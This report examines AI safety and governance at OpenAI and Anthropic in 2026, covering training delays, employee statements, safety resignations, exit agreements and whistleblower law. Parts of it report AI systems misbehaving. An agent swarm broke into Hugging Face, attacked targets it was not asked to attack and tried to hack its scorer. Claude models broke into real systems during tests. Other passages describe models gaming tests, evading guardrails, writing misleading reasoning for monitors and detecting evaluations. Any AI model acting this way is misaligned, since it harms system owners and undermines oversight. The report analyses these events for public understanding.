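OpenAI also had a business reason to slow down that autumn. Altman told staff in September that it might slow down together with its rivals. That same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its computers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve its existing customers gives up less by delaying its next model. Altman says safety, not business pressure, should set the speed of development, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden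 of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In September, both may have favored slowing down.

#### Harm below the thresholds

Both companies' rules deal mainly with catastrophes, so a model can pass every test and still cause ordinary harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has focused since its first safety policy on disasters that may happen later, and has paid too little attention to harm from the products people use now. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to try to write malware, and cybersecurity researchers say someone used it to steal Mexican government data.

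Khlaaf is right that "the safeguards the company called necessary" is a low bar if the company chooses which dangers count. But it would be hard to sell a general-purpose tool that nobody could use for fraud, and an engineered pandemic would be much worse than a stolen database. Anthropic's priorities are defensible, although its customers may not realise how much those priorities leave out.

### Is capability growing faster than control?

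The evidence of a widening gap is strongest here, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

#### The break-ins of 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The agents also tried to hack the program that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal.

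OpenAI treated the break-in as a failure of both containment and training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its work and shifted resources towards safety.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. In its letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the configuration and denied that the incidents were evidence of "misaligned goals". It later revised that position in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judging that the models had misbehaved because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

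The second account is more convincing. A wrong setting explains how Claude could reach the internet, but not why it carried on when the evidence suggested that the targets were real. The first account was also the one Anthropic gave to the people deciding whether to regulate it.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN and The Indian Express. With four developers affected in one summer, the problem is hard to blame on one careless team. The incidents all happened before release, so rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered them.

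#### What employees asked for in July

In late July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They warned of a real risk that AI research done by AI would speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

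Press reports give different numbers of signatories because reporters counted on different days. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the total for 28 July. The statement soon showed 1,171 names, and later reports give more than 1,300.

The headline of ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, overstates what the employees' statement asks for. Those who signed wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary, and some of them may not want to slow down yet. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so this was not a revolt against management. The statement says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By signing it, two of the people best placed to resist that pressure said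 publicly that they needed help.

#### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei made his own case on 12 September, citing faster progress since roughly the summer and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei has a good view of the technology, but he gave no calculation behind this forecast that outsiders could check.

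His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

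He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. But current models, he argued, provide plenty of useful evidence, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

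Anthropic's six-week training delay is a serious commercial risk, though it is short compared with a year or two. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei saying that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Anthropic also announced the delay days after its shares had fallen below their offer price, which was a bad time to worry investors. In the extra time, its staff have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.

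If Mowshowitz is right that the S-1 committed Anthropic to slow down only along with the whole industry, the delay goes beyond what the company told investors in October. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI disclosed a similar step with its next flagship model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026). Both companies are waiting for now, which is the good outcome in the two-company game, but neither has promised to keep waiting if the other stops.

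#### The Axios report of 24 November

Six days before those announcements, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

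The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, including by getting around safety guardrails. The strongest models also show less of their reasoning, or write out a misleading version for the people and programs monitoring them. One researcher said that once models are clever enough to trick their makers, many of today's methods "sort of go out the window".

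Sources also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputed that such models exist or that they are hard to control.

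Two dozen sources can't show how common these doubts are. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September, some of the sources were outsiders, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report is better evidence about the models themselves, because the companies' conduct is consistent with it. OpenAI had shelved a model in September because of deception, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models within a week of the story.

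Some insiders would keep the best models inside the companies to limit the danger. This would address the complaint about reckless releases, but most of the danger would remain. The Hugging Face agents came from an unreleased model. A model can also speed up AI research without being released, and The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The public would know less about models that stayed inside the companies.

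Control has improved too. Astra cheated far less in OpenAI's tests than its predecessor did, and OpenAI can now shut down a research job in seconds. But GPT-6.1 Astra, meant to be the next flagship, was worse in some of these respects. So far, behaviour has not improved steadily with each generation the way capability has.

### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic asks people to judge it by whether its presence makes the whole field safer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and asks why the company winning that competition should be trusted to set the pace. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. These concerns are a good argument for regulation, which Amodei also wants, but they help less in deciding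 what Anthropic should do until regulation arrives.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic runs two races at once, one to build superintelligence and one to set the best example of safety, and draws its rivals into both. He considers the best example so far "woefully inadequate", which would mean it does not justify the race to superintelligence. He thinks Amodei assumes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is right, Anthropic's failings are lapses it can fix, but if the technical problem is much harder, even a perfectly run Anthropic could not make the risks acceptable.

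Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues that some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. If a problem needs ten years of sequential work, a one-year delay won't be enough to solve it, however many researchers join in. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* applies this argument to Anthropic. Its author believes the company is sincere about perhaps needing to slow AI development for 6 to 12 months, but wishes it would warn people that the world may have to stop development for more than a decade.

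Amodei's best defence is that good practices spread between companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear.

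Outsiders can follow the adoption of embedded evaluators by date. Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit them. The White House included similar steps in the voluntary accord it signed with AI companies later that month, and on 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside it. This is how the race to the top is supposed to work. However, the Hugging Face break-in had given everyone a reason to act, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, about three months before Anthropic delayed any, so some of the pressure to act more safely may have come from OpenAI.

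Even if Anthropic deserves the credit, it may not have needed to lead the field to earn it. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds everyone up, and that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. His case for staying in front therefore depends on the extra influence outweighing the harm from the extra speed. Nobody has measured either, and Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power on the assumption that the influence matters more.

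## Who has left over safety, and what were they free to say?

Safety researchers have resigned publicly from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, but few have disclosed anything that outsiders could check. Some may have had nothing specific to disclose. Others had signed contracts that limited what they could say, and until May 2024 people leaving OpenAI had reason to think they could lose their shares for speaking out.

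The table lists the best-known resignations in rough date order. A checkable claim is one that an outsider could in principle confirm or refute, so general opinions of the company don't count.

| Who | Time at the company | Reason given | Checkable claim | Cost of leaving | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | OpenAI, about 2 years, to April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI | Exit terms threatened vested shares | Risked shares worth about $1.7 million | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
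| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist | OpenAI, over 8 years, to May 2024 | A new project | None | Unknown | Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, head of alignment | OpenAI, over 3 years, to May 2024 | Products came before safety culture and processes | His team struggled to get computing power | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | OpenAI, 6 years, to October 2024 | Wanted independence | OpenAI's reviews made it hard to publish on some topics | Unknown | An institute for auditing AI companies |
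| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | Anthropic, 2½ years, to February 2026 | Wanted work fully in keeping with his integrity | None | Unknown | Writing, and perhaps a poetry degree |
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher | OpenAI, 2 years, to February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI was putting adverts in ChatGPT | Unknown | Not announced |
| Shaya Zarkesh, head of a research infrastructure team | Anthropic, nearly 2 years, to about August 2026 | Doubted that Anthropic makes the world better off | Anthropic loosened safety policies because of competition | Unknown | Not announced |
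| Jacob Coxon, researcher | Anthropic, 4 months, to September 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by 2030 | All his Anthropic shares | Not announced |
| David Robinson, head of launch safety reports | OpenAI, 3½ years, to October 2026 | A "broken" culture | Failures are growing as models improve | Unknown | Not announced |

Sutskever is the least certain case of someone leaving over safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says he left amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. But Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

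The cost column is mostly blank because people who leave rarely say how many shares they own. Someone who resigns normally loses only unvested shares, which do not yet belong to them. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that nothing vests at Anthropic until an employee has worked there for six months. He left two months before that, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Under the same rule, Zarkesh probably left with some Anthropic stock. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that after Robinson resigned, some readers demanded that everyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. The request is fair, but few have met it so far.

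### What Jan Leike claimed

Leike and Sutskever ran OpenAI's Superalignment team together and resigned in the same week. On 17 May 2024, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman reported. He complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made its research harder and harder.

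Leike's claim about computing power is the most useful to outsiders because reporters could check it, and *Fortune*'s sources later supported it. His claim about culture is a judgement, though he was in a good position to make it because he knew how managers treated his own team's requests. He would have seen less of how other teams tested a product before launch.

Leike did not accuse OpenAI of releasing a dangerous model, breaking the law or violating its Preparedness Framework. He also did not mention OpenAI's promise to give his team a fifth of its computing power.

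Editor & Publisher's headline said that Leike thought "safety" had taken a back seat, leaving out the words "culture and processes." Leike was worried about whether OpenAI would be ready for much more capable models, but a reader of the headline could easily have thought he meant the ChatGPT of 2024. His complaint was like saying that a carmaker has neglected its crash-testing department, which can go on for years before the cars it sells are any less safe.

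Leike joined Anthropic later that month and continued the same research there. This fits his stated reason for leaving, but it also meant he now worked for OpenAI's closest competitor.

### What Mrinank Sharma wrote

Sharma led the team at Anthropic that researches defences against misuse. He posted his farewell letter on 9 February 2026, after sharing it with colleagues. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints it in full. Most of it is thanks, an account of his work and his plans. In one passage that bears on Anthropic's conduct, Sharma says he has noticed many times "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He has seen this in himself, in society at large and in the organisation, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

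Sharma says that people at Anthropic are under pressure to neglect their values. He doesn't say that they gave in, name a decision he objected to or identify where the pressure came from. The pressure could have been commercial, but he never mentions money, customers or a launch. His best-known line, that "the world is in peril", is about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI is one.

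Parts of the letter are favourable to Anthropic. Sharma writes that he achieved what he wanted there and is especially proud of recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms" to help the company live up to its values. But he also writes that he wants to contribute in a way that feels "fully in my integrity", and a reader may reasonably infer that his job no longer let him.

News reports made the letter more definite than it was.

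- The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* turned a difficulty that Sharma had seen throughout his time at Anthropic into a decline. He made no comparison between Anthropic's past and its present.
- Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* listed the industry's "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, among the crises he feared. In the letter, sycophancy appears among the research achievements that he was grateful for.
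- Business Today (2026) promoted him to Anthropic's head of AI safety, although he led one of several safety teams.

Other writers thought he had said almost nothing. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked it as "extreme vagueposting". Their reading fits the letter better than The Decoder's. Still, Sharma wrote to colleagues who already knew what he had been working on and arguing about, so they may have understood more than the public could.

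Two weeks after the letter, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Someone in Sharma's position could well have known about the new policy in advance, but nothing in the letter refers to it.

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week and was much more specific. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which Altman had described in 2024 as a "last resort". In a *New York Times* essay that Global News quotes, she argued that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that adverts built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She had come to think OpenAI no longer asked the questions she was there to work on. Anyone could confirm that the adverts existed, but her warning about manipulation was a prediction, and it concerned harm to ordinary users rather than a catastrophe.

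Global News wrote that both researchers had expressed grave concern about the erosion of guiding principles. Hitzig had, but Sharma had not.

### Departures since September 2026

#### David Robinson

Robinson is unusual because, according to 爱范儿, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his 3 October essay in *The Atlantic*, which argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that the work needs the rigour of a nuclear power plant.

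Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

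Robinson's argument doesn't depend on inside information, since the practice and the break-in were both public. He adds the judgement of somebody who watched a dozen launches from the inside. He repeated it a week later in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). A stricter rule might not satisfy him, because he thinks the problem lies in how people at OpenAI work rather than in what the framework requires.

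#### Three researchers whom OpenAI fired

Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They are not in the table because they did not choose to leave, but their case shows how uncertain the limits on speech can be for current employees.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored,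 and said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody at OpenAI could tell what was allowed. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

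The public can't settle this dispute, because neither side has said exactly what information was involved. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, sensibly argued that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information matters a great deal in judging such a drastic step. 爱范儿 reports that he thought OpenAI had not disclosed enough. Whoever was right, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to share less with them.

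#### Shaya Zarkesh

Zarkesh left Anthropic around August without a public statement and explained why three months later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he describes joining in October 2024 to research reinforcement learning and later leading an internal research infrastructure team. He still believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

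Zarkesh argues that this sincerity leads to compromises on safety. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify compromises that each can look reasonable. He writes that he was gradually disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

Outsiders can partly check the history he gives. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He cites two policy changes as concessions to competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business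 customer does with its models. Such records can help a company detect misuse.

Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers stronger models to copy and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He considers it worse that the company's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation. He suspects a self-serving bias. If OpenAI's leaders are trustworthy, the safety argument for outrunning them is weaker, so people at Anthropic have an incentive to distrust them. He includes himself, and writes that he did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left.

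This is the most developed criticism by anyone in the table, and Zarkesh also credits Anthropic for its embedded evaluators and its training delay. But he reveals no hidden breach. Both policy changes he cites were already public, and his claim about the bar for falling behind is an impression for which he gives no example. He formed some of his views after leaving, in hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, so his letter isn't purely a report of what he saw at work.

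### People who left quietly or joined a rival

Some safety staff leave without criticising anyone. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The timing suggests that the merger was related to his departure, but managers often lose their posts in reorganisations without any dispute over principle. Lilian Weng, an earlier head of safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief.

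A quiet exit can follow a serious dispute. Landymore reports that before the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging work critical of AI's effects. Outsiders know of the message only because someone passed it to the press. Cunningham published no letter, but his complaint was more specific than Sharma's.

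Researchers also move in both directions between the two companies. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in 2024, and Schulman moved on to Thinking Machines in February 2025. In early 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to Hawley, he wrote that AI brought risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to prepare. He presumably thinks he can reduce the danger from OpenAI. His move is hard to read as a criticism of Anthropic, and a list of "safety departures" that included it would be misleading. People also leave for ordinary reasons such as money, boredom or a better post, so raw turnover rates are hard to interpret.

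### How OpenAI tied silence to shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason to stay silent. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested over several years, and long-serving employees could hold units worth far more than their salaries.

Employees who resigned from OpenAI received a departure agreement with a non-disparagement clause (a promise never to criticise the company) and a ban on revealing that the clause existed. Companies often offer severance pay in return for such a promise, and the employee can refuse the extra money. OpenAI's documents instead let it cancel equity units that had already vested if the employee did not sign. OpenAI also had leverage because its units did not trade on a public market. Former employees could cash them in only at sales that the company organised, and it could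 decide who took part.

Secrecy made the arrangement more effective, because outsiders who heard no complaints from people leaving OpenAI could not know that those employees had all been asked to promise not to complain.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He later told the *New York Times* that his units were worth about $1.7 million, and he estimated that they made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth. He wrote about his decision online, and on 17 May, the day of Leike's posts, the news site Vox published the terms.

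Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, and his signature was on some of them. He may have signed without reading closely, but the power appeared in more than one document.

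Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them, and removed the clause from its standard departure papers. In June it reportedly promised former staff the same access to share sales as current staff.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat. It may still have worked, since people who stayed silent because of it would not have tested it. Silence from anyone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Silence since then is somewhat better evidence, except from people with mutual agreements, whose number is not public.

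### What Anthropic asks of its leavers

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, in some severance agreements. After critics raised this in July 2024, a co-founder wrote that the company had been removing them. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. He also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. There is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested shares.

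In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The company can amend this promise, like the rest of the policy. Still, Zarkesh published a letter doubting that Anthropic's existence does any good a week after the company listed its shares, when it had the most reason to object. This suggests that Anthropic no longer pays departing employees for their silence, since he would have been an obvious person to pay.

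Confidentiality agreements remain a separate restriction. They forbid revealing private facts, even in praise, whereas non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism, even if it rests on public facts. Vendrov (2026), who had a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* more than three years later. He weighted it towards emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembered those best and partly because sharing them didn't violate "the spirit of the confidentiality agreements" he had signed. He also changed personal details.

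He describes, for example, a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity. This is informative about Anthropic's culture, but it would not help anyone judge a model's safety. An honest former employee who respects such an agreement will tend to write about moods, conversations and values, because the agreement allows it. Sharma's letter fits this pattern, although his taste for poetry may explain it just as well.

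### What the law protects

The main American law written for this situation is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for certain disclosures and from using contracts to prevent those disclosures. Both prohibitions are narrower than they may sound.

The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. Sharma and Robinson would probably have qualified, but Zarkesh, who ran research infrastructure, probably would not have. An earlier draft also covered contractors and advisers, but legislators removed them.

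The employee may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by lying about catastrophic risk or breaking its published framework. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

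They may take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators.

An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had legitimate reasons to do the same thing anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform their directors every quarter.

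SB 53 protects none of the public statements in the table, because the people who made them posted on X, published essays or spoke to reporters instead of going to the recipients the statute lists. Most of their complaints would not have qualified anyway, since a broken culture or advertising in a chatbot isn't a specific danger of mass death. The law would not have protected Korbak from being fired even if he had told METR about a real catastrophic risk, because METR is a private nonprofit and the statute doesn't list such bodies. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 and still fire someone for telling an independent evaluator too much.

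A second weakness is that the companies have separate compliance documents. If SB 53 covers only those, an Anthropic employee who reported a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy could not claim to have reported a violation of the law, and would instead have to show that the breach created a specific and substantial danger.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who tells the government or a superior about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The federal securities regulator (the SEC) forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before speaking to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right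 to make such disclosures.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its employees one more protection. Federal law protects staff of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic has now described its safety practices to investors, so the law could protect an employee who reports that the company knowingly misdescribed them. OpenAI's staff won't get the same protection until their company lists.

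A wider federal proposal has stalled. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and cover reports of security flaws and of dangers that AI poses to public safety or national security, even where no law has been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

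### What stays confidential

Even a well-protected whistleblower can't publish a company's trade secrets, which can include a model's design, its training methods, unpublished test results and the weak points in a security system. Federal law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but that immunity doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

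Some of this secrecy protects the public, since a detailed account of how researchers got past a model's biological weapons filters would help people seeking such weapons. But the same rules cover facts that would let outsiders check a former employee's claims, such as how much computing power a safety team received, which warnings managers overruled and how an unreleased model behaved. Leike could write that his team had struggled for computing power, but a rough figure came only from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

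Zarkesh names another closely guarded fact, the rate at which a company's base models are getting better at predicting text they have not seen. This rate roughly measures how fast the underlying technology is improving, and so how urgent the safety work is. OpenAI published its own record in November 2026, a decision Zarkesh discusses at some length in his letter. He gives no comparable figures for Anthropic, where he had worked for nearly two years.

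## How did observers read Jacob Coxon's resignation?

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a seven-post thread on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reported that the first post had 169 million views five days later. Some readers took the thread as proof that Anthropic was unsafe. Others thought it was old news, marketing, a false prophecy or a good reason to pass a law.

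### What Coxon knew and what he claimed

Coxon was 27. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o among other projects, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). He moved to Anthropic in 2026. He did pretraining research at both companies, which gave him a close view of progress but not of release decisions. He was not senior and did not work on a safety team.

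Coxon wrote that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which readers could mistake for three years at each. He told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo cites a report that he started in July, which would make it about two months, and some critics said six weeks. On any of these counts, he left before his first Anthropic shares vested, and most of his first-hand knowledge comes from OpenAI, where he still owns shares.

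Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan reported. He thought Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to be as responsible. Anthropic makes a similar argument for building frontier models, but Coxon sees that argument as the problem.

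He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes looked excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made a similar complaint in November.

Coxon came closest to reporting something from inside when he said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous. But Coxon gave Mills no figures, so an outsider can't tell from his account how often models detect tests.

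### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon posted. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

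Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align these AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

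Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to put on extinction, but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

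Outsiders can learn more from these replies than from the resignation. Hubinger's job is to know whether Anthropic can align a superintelligence, and he said publicly that it can't yet. He and the others confirmed what people at the companies believe and how little they know about controlling future models, but none of them, in the replies these outlets quote, accused either company of misconduct. People who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to join in, so the replies aren't evidence of what share of Anthropic's thousands of employees agree with him.

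In response, Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo.

### How Amodei answered

Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He had published his essay calling for a slower pace the day before.

paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agree about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon wrote that a solution might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon also thought that the last stage of the race to superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", while Amodei promised to let outside evaluators watch a company that would still set its own pace.

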